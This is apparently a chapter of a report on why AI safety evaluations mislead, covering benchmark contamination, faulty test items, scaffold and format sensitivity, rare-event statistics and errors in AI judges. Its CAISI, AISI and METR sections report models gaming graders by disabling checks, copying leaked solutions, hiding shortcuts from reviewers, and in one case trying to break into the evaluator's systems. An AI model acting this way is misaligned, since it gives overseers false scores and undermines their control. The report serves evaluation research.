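Leaked answers make a capability test more likely to raise a false alarm. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, 200 have the dangerous capability and 180 of those pass the test. If a leak raises the pass rate among incapable models from 5% to 30%, 240 incapable models pass instead of 40, and the probability that a passing model is capable falls from about 82% to 43%. A fail remains almost as informative as before, because the probability that a failing model is capable rises only from 2.6% to 3.4%.

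Inflated scores can also cause false reassurance later. If last year's model got a high score from leaked answers and did no harm after release, an evaluator may conclude that such a score does not indicate danger, and then approve a new model that earned the same score through real ability.

In a propensity test, a leak makes the model look safer than it is. A model that has read about a scenario designed to tempt it into blackmail may recognise the scenario and behave well, whatever it would do in a real case. Anthropic chose not to report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on three families of extreme scenarios because the model often wrote that it thought it was being tested. A leak would cause the same error, but the model's comments don't prove there was one, since a model can find a scenario far-fetched without having read about it.

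Faulty items that reject correct work understate a model's ability, which pushes towards false reassurance, while those that accept incorrect work overstate it. *CodeAssay* (2026), a set of programming tasks, repaired its own test items and then regraded 1,890 stored answers. The repairs changed 170 marks, or 9.0%: 83 went from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass. Because these changes nearly cancelled out, the overall pass rate moved by only about 0.2 percentage points. The original marks were therefore good enough for estimating the average, but not for a safety judgment that depends on whether a model solved a few of the hardest tasks.

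### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks in which a model must fix a real problem in open-source Python software. OpenAI released it in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark and filtered out those with serious faults. The model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix. Hidden tests from the original human fix then check whether the model's code works.

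Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI investigated whether the models or the tasks were the cause. It picked the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults in the tests, the description or both. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details of the original fix, such as a function name that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. Another 5.1% had other faults.

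The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI selected because o3 had trouble with them, not to all 500. It comes to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark, and OpenAI describes these tasks as extremely difficult or impossible to solve. If all 82 were impossible, a perfect programmer would score only about 84%, and no model could legitimately reach a threshold of 85%. Because OpenAI left out the tasks that o3 solved every time, it was much more likely to catch tests that were too strict than tests that were too lenient.

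GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and GPT-5.2 correctly recalled in its written reasoning which version of the software had introduced that setting.

To see how widespread such memorization was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 could see the original fix and had 15 turns to try different approaches. One AI judge rated how much task-specific information each reply revealed. In the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5's questions hadn't revealed too much. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks, and in one case Gemini needed only the task's ID to do so.

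This shows that the models had seen some of the answers, but not how much that raised their scores. OpenAI found evidence that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen in training, but did not estimate the size of the effect. The 31 near-impossible tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, which gives a rough sense of the scale. On a faulty task, though, passing from memory may bring a model's score closer to its real ability, because its own solution might have been correct and still failed.

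Although fixing software isn't dangerous in itself, OpenAI tracks and forecasts how well models can do software engineering on their own as part of its Preparedness Framework, the policy that contains its danger thresholds. A misleading coding score can therefore distort OpenAI's view of how close its models are to a threshold. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended that developers use SWE-Bench Pro instead.

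### SWE-Bench Pro

The new benchmark had serious faults too. It has 731 public tasks, and the best score on them rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted the recommendation. An automatic filter had flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents judged 200 of them broken, with a researcher making the final decision. Human engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken.

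*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* warned against the switch the day after OpenAI first recommended it. The post describes an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with help from Claude. The most common fault was tests that were too lenient, many of which barely checked the required work. A random sample is more likely to reveal this fault because it includes tasks that models pass. OpenAI's engineers also saw it more often than the AI agents did. They named it as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1%.

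In October, Scale AI, which made SWE-Bench Pro, released a repaired version. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%). This figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because almost half of the 480 only needed changes to the grading files or a note about the test environment. When the team reworded a task, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution had to solve it from the new instructions alone. Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on the 642 remaining tasks. Faults in the test probably caused much of what had looked like a limit on the best models' ability.

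Dan and colleagues also report that one leading model copied the reference solution from the code-sharing site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 amount to almost 16 percentage points on the original benchmark. They summarise another team's repair of SWE-Bench Pro, in which closing the leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 failures into passes.

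Some evaluators had closed these routes themselves. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety reports that models could look up the fixes online or in the project's later history. It hid that history and blocked GitHub, but warned that the official copies of the benchmark might still let models find the fixes. On SWE-bench Verified, the research group Epoch AI allows no network access and deletes all project history from after the problem was reported. Two evaluators can therefore publish scores under the same benchmark name when only one of them has blocked access to the answers.

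AI auditors make this sort of checking cheaper, but they raise many false alarms. In Scale's review, AI-assisted audits marked 200 tasks as suspect. Human engineers rejected the flags on 45 of them, including 26 flags for supposedly leaked solutions. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes a test of such auditors on faults that benchmark maintainers had already acknowledged. Crediting an auditor for every faulty task it flagged, even when it gave the wrong reason, overstated the share of faults it found by up to 54 percentage points.

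### CAISI's search of its own transcripts

In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reviewed transcripts of its past evaluations, looking for successes that the models hadn't properly earned. Hamin and Edelman's overview divides these into two categories. In solution contamination, the model gets information that improperly reveals the answer. In grader gaming, it exploits a gap in the automatic scoring to get credit without doing the intended task. Evaluators can prevent solution contamination by blocking access to the information, but preventing grader gaming requires better scoring.

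| Benchmark | What the model did | Category | Runs solved this way (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | Looked up answers or walkthroughs online | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up later versions of the code | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in the code | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (attacks using known flaws) | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

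On the 40 Cybench tasks, CAISI found three such successes by GPT-5, one by o3 and none by the other models. It ran the models different numbers of times, so these counts don't show which model was most prone to them. The percentages are small, but the cases weren't evenly spread. On CVE-Bench, several models found a way around the same few of the 15 tasks, so results on those tasks are weak evidence of whether any model can exploit the intended flaw.

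CAISI, the evaluator, contributed to some of these problems. Its instructions for Cybench did not forbid models from looking up the answers, and it accidentally left one solution in a configuration file that models could open. CAISI's *Background* therefore defines cheating by whether the solution went against what the evaluator meant to test, regardless of whether the model broke a rule or understood that it was doing so.

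CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how CAISI used AI reviewers because there were too many transcripts for people to read. Each reviewer receives the transcript, the score, the intended solution and a list of known shortcuts for that benchmark, with examples of what does and doesn't count. Three models review each transcript and rate their confidence in any finding from 1 to 10. CAISI reported the cases with an average of at least 5, and people checked every reported case of successful cheating. Averaging reduces the effect of one reviewer's mistake, but it can also exclude a correct finding. If one reviewer is right and gives a 9 while the other two give a 2, the average is 4.3 and the case is not reported.

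CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with reviewers that flag too much and then narrowing the criteria by hand. On hacking challenges, reviewers often mistook legitimate solutions for shortcuts, but they became much more reliable when given the intended solution. CAISI also advises evaluators to state exactly the rules they intend to enforce, share transcripts or at least their settings, and remove leaked solutions from the environment.

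Deciding how much internet access to allow is harder. CAISI now runs coding tests fully offline but lets models in hacking tests install software and visit a list of approved sites, because this access often has legitimate uses, such as reading a program's documentation. Real attackers can use the whole internet, so an evaluator who blocks too much of it prevents contamination but fails to elicit the model's full ability.

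### AISI's count of attempted shortcuts

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, measured how often models try to take shortcuts, whether or not they succeed. An AI monitor read transcripts from hacking tests and flagged any action that was outside the task's scope or against its rules. All five models had tried at least one such action. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with 475 runs per model. AISI treats the rates as minimums because the monitor may have missed cases.

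These figures show how much checking an evaluator now has to do, but they don't mean that 8–14% of the scores were false. AISI's staff read the transcripts behind its published results by hand, and to the best of AISI's knowledge no shortcut in them went undetected. More capable models didn't try shortcuts more often, so AISI suspects that training methods matter more than ability.

Asking the model afterwards is a poor check. The models didn't reliably report their prohibited actions, and they described those actions as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the shortcut either, so a reviewer has to look at the model's actions as well as its writing.

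In AISI's most serious case, AISI had misconfigured a task so that nobody could solve it, and the model responded by trying to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. The model failed, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems. OpenAI disclosed that Irregular, while testing OpenAI's models, had told them they had no internet access but had left the public internet open to them through a misconfiguration. Isolation can also fail when the evaluator has set it up on purpose, as it did when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Angulo and colleagues note that accounts differ on whether the models reached any answers there.

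### How evaluators detect leaks

Transcripts can reveal answers that a model found during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of severity: a search result that names the benchmark, a page that gives away some of the question's context, and a page with both the question and the answer. Evaluators can check for each of these in the transcript's record of searches and opened pages. Answers learned in training leave no such record, so evaluators have to look for them indirectly.

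Some benchmark makers put a marker string, a long random code, in every file. AI developers can then filter out any document that contains the code, and outsiders can check whether a model can reproduce it. The method works only if developers do the filtering, and it misses copies of the questions posted without the code.

Overlap searches look for runs of words that appear in both the test and the training data. They need access to the training data, which outside evaluators rarely have, and rewording easily defeats them. A 20-word question contains 16 runs of five consecutive words. Changing every fifth word alters all 16, so a search for five-word matches finds nothing, although anyone who had seen the altered question would still know the answer. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on rephrased test questions brought a fairly small model up to GPT-4's level on the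 test. Overlap searches also produce false matches because unrelated documents share common phrases, so *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) treats each match only as a lead until a person has checked the original source.

Twin questions are newly written to test the same skill as the originals at the same difficulty. If a model does much better on the originals, it has probably seen them. It is hard to write enough twins that match the originals in difficulty. With 100 originals, 100 twins and a model that scores about 80%, chance can easily produce a gap of up to 11 percentage points. If the twins follow the general pattern of the test too closely, they also can't show that a model has learned that pattern.

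A date split compares a model's scores on questions from before and after the end of its training data. A sharp drop on the later questions suggests that the model memorized the earlier ones, though the later ones may be harder. Evaluators usually have to rely on the developer for the cutoff date. A question written after that date can still be based on an older source in the training data, and a model with internet access during the test may find the answer online.

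In a verbatim completion test, such as OpenAI's questioning of the three models, the evaluator gives the model part of an item and asks for the rest. If the model exactly reproduces a long, unusual passage, that is strong evidence that it has seen the item. Failure to reproduce the passage is only weak evidence that it hasn't, because a model can benefit from having seen an answer without being able to recite it, and it may have been trained not to recite documents.

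If a model's training data is secret, none of these methods can show that the model has not seen a test. Angulo and colleagues therefore want evaluators to state, for each of five kinds of contamination, whether they controlled it, didn't control it or don't know. They audited 38 system cards, benchmark papers and outside evaluations. Only 5% fully reported how the evaluators had dealt with test items in the training data, and none covered all five kinds of contamination.

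### Throwing out suspicious successes

Evaluators who can remove successes that look improper can also use that power to lower a worrying score, and the effect can be large. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR usually counts such runs as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours at a 50% success rate. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours, because this removed all the data on several of the long tasks that mattered most.

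METR published all three numbers and said that none of them was a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other scores that OpenAI had supplied. Publishing all three numbers is a good answer to the suspicion of manipulation, since readers can see how much the result depends on the rule, though they can't tell from this which number is closest to the truth.

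CAISI recommends discarding improper successes when they are rare and marking them as failures when they are common. That is reasonable for comparing models, but a failure mark implies that the model couldn't have done the task properly, and often it could. In Scale's tests, 237 of the 351 copied solutions were on tasks that the model still solved when it couldn't copy, perhaps from memory in some cases. Marking all 351 as failures would have hidden those 237 successes. When a dangerous-capability verdict depends on such runs, the evaluator should block the shortcut and run the tasks again.

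Some shortcuts are also evidence of danger. If a model breaks out of its test environment to look for the answers, an evaluator can fairly give it no marks for the task, because it has not shown the skill being tested. The evaluator still has to take the break-out into account in the safety judgment, because it shows that the model can escape a test environment.

The objection is strongest against evaluators who check only one kind of result. Correcting spurious failures, as METR's elicitation procedure requires, can only raise the score, while removing leaked successes can only lower it. Under METR's guidelines, a noticeable drop after exclusions is a sign of gaming, but removing real leaks also produces such a drop. An outside reviewer can distinguish gaming from legitimate removal only by seeing the excluded transcripts and checking that the evaluator examined the failures just as carefully.

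## Prompt wording, question format and too few runs

A test with no leaks and no faulty items can still give the same model different scores depending on how the evaluator words the instructions, whether they offer answer options and what scaffold they use. A score is sensitive to wording or format if it changes when the evaluator asks for the same thing in another, equally reasonable way. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites an older test of GPT-3.5 on 53 tasks, using 320 prompt formats. Changing the format changed the model's accuracy by a median of 6.4 percentage points, and by 56 points on one task. Newer models still have this weakness. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), based on tests of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, reports that AI agents often cope with a failed connection but can fail when someone rewords a request.

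Evaluators err when they treat the result from one wording or question format as a fixed property of the model. A test for social bias, for example, can offer three possible answers or let the model reply freely, and neither version necessarily gets the highest score. Relying on one version can cause false reassurance or a false alarm, depending on which one the evaluator happened to choose. This problem differs from weak elicitation, where the evaluator missed a better set-up, because there may be no better wording or format.

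### Six models, four benchmarks and three scaffolds

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how much these choices affect safety benchmark results. The study tested the February 2026 versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2 on four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias, and TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A combination of XSTest and OR-Bench tests whether they refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. The fourth tests for sycophancy, meaning agreement with whatever the user seems to believe. All except XSTest/OR-Bench are multiple-choice.

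Each model answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds, which produced 60,112 scored runs in total. ReAct lets the model reason in steps and use simple tools. The multi-agent scaffold has a second copy of the model criticise the first one's answer. Map-reduce has the model split the question into parts, sends each part to a separate "worker" copy, and combines the workers' answers.

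On average, the models answered safely 75.9% of the time when asked directly, 75.1% with ReAct and 75.0% with the multi-agent scaffold. Gringras had decided in advance to treat differences within 2 points as negligible, and both scaffolds met that standard. With map-reduce, the figure fell to 68.6%, which is 7.3 points lower than when the models were asked directly, or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions. The 95% confidence interval for that drop (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) was 6.4 to 8.1 points.

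Part of the fall happened because map-reduce changed the questions. When the models split up a multiple-choice question, they usually dropped the answer options. Of the 150 questions Gringras traced, 75 had options, but only 8 of the 423 prompts that reached the workers did. The final step included the options again, but the workers had already answered without them. When Gringras reran 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions with the options restored, Opus 4.6 recovered 91% of the loss, DeepSeek 66%, Mistral 63%, GPT-5.2 40% and Llama 4 none. In a smaller test with DeepSeek on 50 BBQ questions, Gringras's map-reduce lowered the score by 28 points, while a version built with the LangChain software, whose workers also receive the original question, lowered it by only 4.

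The averages hide large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, the map-reduce scaffold lowered Opus 4.6's rate of independent answers from 49.0% to 32.2% and raised Llama 4's from 11.0% to 29.8%. The average over the five models tested changed by 0.4 points, so an evaluator who looked only at the average would have concluded that the scaffold made no difference.

Gringras measured the effect of format in a separate experiment with 4,400 runs. Five models answered 220 questions with and without answer options, both directly and through a scaffold that kept the whole question. The table gives the share of safe or correct answers.

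| Test | Questions | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 pp |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 pp |
| BBQ | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 pp |
| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 pp |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 pp |

Format changed the scores by about 5 to 20 points, except on the ten questions about AI, where the difference could easily be chance. It also changed which model looked least sycophantic. GPT-5.2 led on the multiple-choice version, with 57.1% against 42.1% for Opus 4.6, but Opus led on the open-ended version, with 75.0% against 60.0% for GPT-5.2. The MMLU result suggests that options can help a model recognise an answer it would not have produced itself. A multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge might therefore make a model seem more dangerous than it is, though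 Gringras did not test dangerous capabilities.

Wording mattered even when the format and the number of steps stayed the same. In another experiment, Gringras used chains of four calls that differed only in how strongly they told the model to check for bias. The mildest chain changed BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points for every model. The strictest lowered it for all six, by between 2.3 points (Opus) and 22.0 points (Mistral). When the passage gave the answer, models under the strictest chain claimed 31.6% of the time that it did not, up from 9.4%. On TruthfulQA, however, a strict instruction to check for misconceptions raised all six models' scores.

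### Can one combined score be reliable?

An evaluator might hope to average out these differences and report a single safety score. Gringras estimated the reliability of such a score on a scale from 0 to 1:

G = V(models) / (V(models) + V(error))

V(models) is the variation in average scores due to lasting differences between the models. V(error) is the variation that arises because particular benchmarks and scaffolds suit some models better than others. If G is close to 1, the models would keep roughly the same positions on other benchmarks and scaffolds of the same kind. The estimate of G was 0.251, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.879.

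That interval ranges from a useless score to a very good one, partly because the calculation included only five models. The study therefore doesn't prove that combined scores are unreliable, but this one is too uncertain to support a release decision without better evidence. Gringras estimates that even a much larger test, with 12 benchmarks and 8 scaffolds, would reach only 0.51.

Claude Opus 4.6 was the main model used to build the study's testing software and was also one of the six models tested. Without Opus, the fall under map-reduce is 5.6 points instead of 7.3, so the main finding holds, but the software may still have suited Opus in ways this check can't detect. In the format comparison, a program read the multiple-choice answers and an AI judge graded the open-ended ones, so some of the 5-to-20-point difference may come from the grading. An AI audit of 30 open-ended BBQ answers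 found no lenient grading, but no human regraded the answers without knowing the original marks. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found that equivalent wordings of a judge's instructions could shift the measured rate of harmful answers by more than 20 points.

### Asking a model what it would do

Many propensity tests describe a situation and ask the model how it would act. In one item from the TrustLLM benchmark, the model is a babysitter and must choose between keeping the child safe and exposing the child to something lethal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that answers to such questions are poor evidence of how the model will behave when it can act. An evaluator who predicts behavior from these answers has to assume that they carry over to the same model inside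 a scaffold, and that the model's behavior carries over from the tested situations to other real ones. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young mainly dispute the first assumption.

In one example, a model reads in a questionnaire that the company will replace it tomorrow with a version that has had more safety training, and that it could secretly copy itself. It then has to say whether it would. An agent in that position would instead see chat messages about lunch, a fire safety policy and a cheerful email about a software update. It would have to work out that the update meant its replacement, and come up with the idea of copying itself and a way to do it using ordinary computer commands. It would also act over many steps and respond to what happened, with a scaffold that gave it memory and prompted it to plan. The inputs, the possible actions, the interaction and the model's internal processing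 all differ from those in the questionnaire.

Some of the cited evidence is fairly direct. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models which usually refuse harmful requests in a chat often carry them out as agents, even when nobody has tried to bypass their safety training. MacDiarmid and colleagues applied standard safety training to a misaligned model and found that it behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. Sensitivity to wording is also a problem, because if a model gives conflicting answers to two descriptions of the same situation, at least one must be a wrong prediction of what it would do.

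Other evidence in the paper is weaker. Several of the studies show that scaffolds make models more capable, which doesn't show that agents act against their stated intentions. A better test would give the same model both the questionnaire and a matching agent task, then compare the results. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and accept that questionnaires can still be valid for narrow risks that arise only in chat. For agents, they want evaluators to show that a test catches models trained to have a known bad tendency, across a range of scaffolds and situations.

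*SchemeArena* (2026) comes closer to testing actions. It gives agents tools, files and tasks, and varies the conditions to see when they pursue hidden aims on their own. It separately measures whether they can do so successfully when given guidance. But another AI model generates the results of the tool calls, so the agents are still acting in a partly simulated environment.

### The best set-up, the average or the worst case

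When reasonable set-ups give different scores, the evaluator has to summarise them in a way that fits the claim. For a claim about what a model can do, the best set-up is usually the right one to use, because an attacker who finds a prompt that works will keep using it. But evaluators should choose that set-up using tasks outside the final test, as in METR's procedure. Suppose that the model solves half of all tasks with each of ten prompts. On a test of 50 tasks, chance typically moves each score by about 7 points. If the ten scores vary independently, the highest will be about 61% on average. The extra 11 points are due to chance, and on average they would disappear if the highest-scoring prompt were tested on new tasks.

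Tuning the set-up on the same tasks used for the final score is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), written by government bodies from nine countries and the EU. It suggests using two to five tasks for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning the set-up and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. In a test with 60 tasks, the safety judgment would then depend on only 12 to 18 of them. The guidance calls the percentages a rule of thumb, and a small test may need a larger final share or more tasks.

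A model's best result is a misleading measure of what it tends to do, because users won't all choose the wording that brings out good behavior. The International Network recommends using the average for typical performance and worst-case figures for risk assessment, although its guidance is mainly about capability tests and doesn't cover propensity tests. Evaluators of propensities should therefore report how much results vary across wordings, formats and scaffolds, and which combination produced the worst result.

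The worst result can also be due to chance. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of misbehaving on each run, whichever of 20 wordings is used, and the evaluator tries each wording 50 times. There is about an 80% chance that at least one wording will show a rate of 6% or more. Before concluding that a wording is dangerous, the evaluator should run it many more times.

An average score also doesn't show whether a model fails on the same tasks every time. Princeton University researchers recommend running each task several times to find out, and used five runs in their own tests. One model might always solve the same five of ten hacking tasks, while another solves each of the ten half the time. Both average 50%, but an attacker who can retry will eventually get the second model to solve all ten tasks and the first to solve only five.

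### No successes in 50 runs

Models can respond differently to the same prompt even when evaluators set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. A small number of runs can therefore miss something a model does only occasionally.

Suppose a model fails a hacking task in all 50 runs. If its true success rate is p, the probability of that result is (1 − p)^50, which falls to 5% when p is about 6%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the evaluator can therefore rule out a success rate above about 6%, but not one of 5% or 1%. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. The table shows why this matters if an attacker can try 5,000 times, assuming that the attempts are independent and that the attacker can tell when one has worked.

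| True success rate | Chance of no success in 50 test runs | Chance of at least one success in 5,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 4.5% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 61% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 99.3% |
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 39% |

Ruling out a success rate of 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without a success. AISI paid an average of $10 per run for its long hacking tests, so at that price 3,000 runs would cost about $30,000 for a single task.

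*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) states that if a behavior occurs at rate ε, an evaluation with m runs will probably miss it when mε is much smaller than 1, but it will probably still appear in N real uses if Nε is about 1 or more. For example, a behavior with a rate of 0.1% would occur an average of 0.05 times in 50 runs and five times in 5,000 uses.

Evaluators can partly get around this by estimating small probabilities instead of waiting for the behavior to occur. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test prompt is to produce the harmful behavior, then uses the riskiest prompts to predict the risk in a much larger set. When it used 900 prompts to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to warn of a serious problem but too rough to settle a close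 decision. The method also depends on which prompts the evaluator includes, so if the danger comes from a rare kind of input that is missing from the sample, the forecast will not account for it.

### More repeats or more questions

Running the same questions again reduces the uncertainty caused by a model's varying answers, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty about how the model would do on other questions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of statistical work that the US standards agency published in February 2026, therefore distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the broader set of similar questions. The confidence interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it also allows for the choice of questions. A safety judgment usually needs this wider interval, since attackers are not limited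 to the evaluator's 40 tasks.

*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes a way to decide how often to repeat each question. The evaluator runs 100 questions ten times each and measures how much the results vary within each question and between questions. The number of repeats, K, is large enough when:

(average variance within a question) / K ≪ (variance between questions' average scores)

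If the variance is 0.10 within questions and 0.15 between them, averaging ten repeats of each question reduces the within-question variance to 0.01, and further repeats add little precision. This rule is meant for estimating an average. An evaluator looking for a rare success may still need thousands of runs.

Evaluators can compare two models or set-ups more precisely, without more data, by asking both the same questions and analysing the answers in pairs. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends this because it cancels out much of the variation in question difficulty. The software it describes gives no statistics for fewer than 15 items. In Gringras's results, for example, the ReAct scaffold lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points. Treating the two sets of answers as unrelated gives a 95% interval from −1.7 to +0.2, which includes zero. Accounting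 for the shared questions narrows it to between −1.2 and −0.2.

Reporting standards now call for some of this information. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reports on chemical and biological tests, requires a confidence interval or similar measure, and gives full credit only if the report also states the number of runs. In January 2026, NIST published draft guidance on automated tests, described in its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The Princeton University researchers, in their comments on the draft, asked NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement and to recommend testing with reworded prompts. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends that evaluators publish the exact prompt template, the number of variants they tried and how they combined the results.

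A confidence interval alone doesn't account for the choice of wording or format. In Gringras's format experiment, Opus 4.6 gave independent answers to 42.1% of the multiple-choice sycophancy questions. With 70 questions, a simple 95% interval would run from about 31% to 54%, far below the 75.0% the model scored on the open-ended version. Gringras therefore recommends that evaluators report both formats for every safety benchmark.

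## Errors and bias in grading

A program can mark multiple-choice answers, but open-ended answers have to be read. Large evaluations produce tens of thousands of open-ended answers, so evaluators usually use an AI judge, which receives the request, the answer and written grading instructions and returns a verdict. A strict judge can make a model look safer or more dangerous, depending on what it is asked to grade. If it grades whether the model did a dangerous task correctly, strictness makes the model look less capable, and false reassurance becomes more likely. If it grades whether an answer is harmful, strictness makes a false alarm more likely. Most research on judges in safety testing concerns harmful answers.

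### How a judge grades

In October 2026 the industry consortium MLCommons published a benchmark of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. The benchmark sends models 264 hazardous requests, first in plain form and then rewritten as jailbreaks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel et al., 2026) describes a judge that checks for a refusal, decodes any disguised text, and then gives the answer two scores from 0 to 2. One score is for how far the answer treats the harmful act as acceptable, and the other is for how much practical help it gives. In most categories, an answer that gets a 2 on either score counts as hazardous, even if it condemns an attack before explaining how to carry it out.

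A judge like this has two error rates, which evaluators can estimate by comparing its verdicts with human labels. The miss rate is the share of hazardous answers that it classifies as safe, and the false-flag rate is the share of safe answers that it classifies as hazardous. MLCommons' judge had a miss rate of 16.4% and a false-flag rate of 37.9%, the best balance among the candidates tested. MLCommons had tuned the judge to keep misses low, which tends to raise false flags.

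Grading errors can come from three sources. A judge may give the same answer different verdicts on different runs. It may consistently apply a stricter or more lenient standard than intended. Or it may be influenced by features unrelated to harm, such as an apology, the length of the answer or the model that wrote it.

Running the judge again reveals only inconsistency, the kind of error that distorts an average least. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, had 11 judges compare pairs of answers twice. GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its verdicts between runs, the most of any judge, but the changes nearly cancelled out, and no tested model's overall result moved by more than one point. A biased judge can look better on this check than a good one. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found that Qwen 3 8B repeated its verdicts almost perfectly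 (0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect) but was the most biased of 21 judges towards answers in a particular position.

### Working back to the true rate

If an evaluator knows both error rates, they can estimate the true share of hazardous answers from the share that the judge flagged. The judge flags 83.6% of the hazardous answers (100% minus the miss rate) and 37.9% of the safe ones:

observed rate = 0.836 × true rate + 0.379 × (1 − true rate)

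observed rate = 0.379 + 0.457 × true rate

Suppose the judge flags 45% of a model's answers as hazardous. Then the true rate is (0.45 − 0.379) / 0.457, or about 15.5%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 155 are hazardous, and the judge flags 130 of those. It also flags 320 of the 845 safe ones, so more than two-thirds of the flagged answers are safe.

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way for AI judges. The correction makes the estimate less precise, because dividing by 0.457 more than doubles any sampling error. An uncertainty of 3 points in the observed rate becomes 6.6 points in the corrected one. The result also depends heavily on the judge's error rates. The same observed rate of 45% would imply a true rate of 20.6% if the false-flag rate were 35%, but 9.4% if it were 41%. *Bias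 and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the divisor is small, as it is for a weak judge.

The correction adds less sampling error when the judge is more accurate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of review comments made a similar point. GPT-5.4 recognised 87.1% of the similar pairs and wrongly matched 3.2% of the others. The divisor is the difference between these rates, 0.839, so the correction enlarged the sampling error by about a fifth.

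A judge that misses most failures causes the opposite problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that monitored AI agents handling customers' transactions and recognised only about a fifth of known failure patterns. If such a judge never raised a false flag, an observed failure rate of 2% would mean a true rate of about 10%. When the judge reports no failures, the formula returns zero, but the agents may still be failing in ways the judge cannot detect. Evaluators need human labels to distinguish undetected failures from a true rate of zero.

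### When one correction does not fit every model

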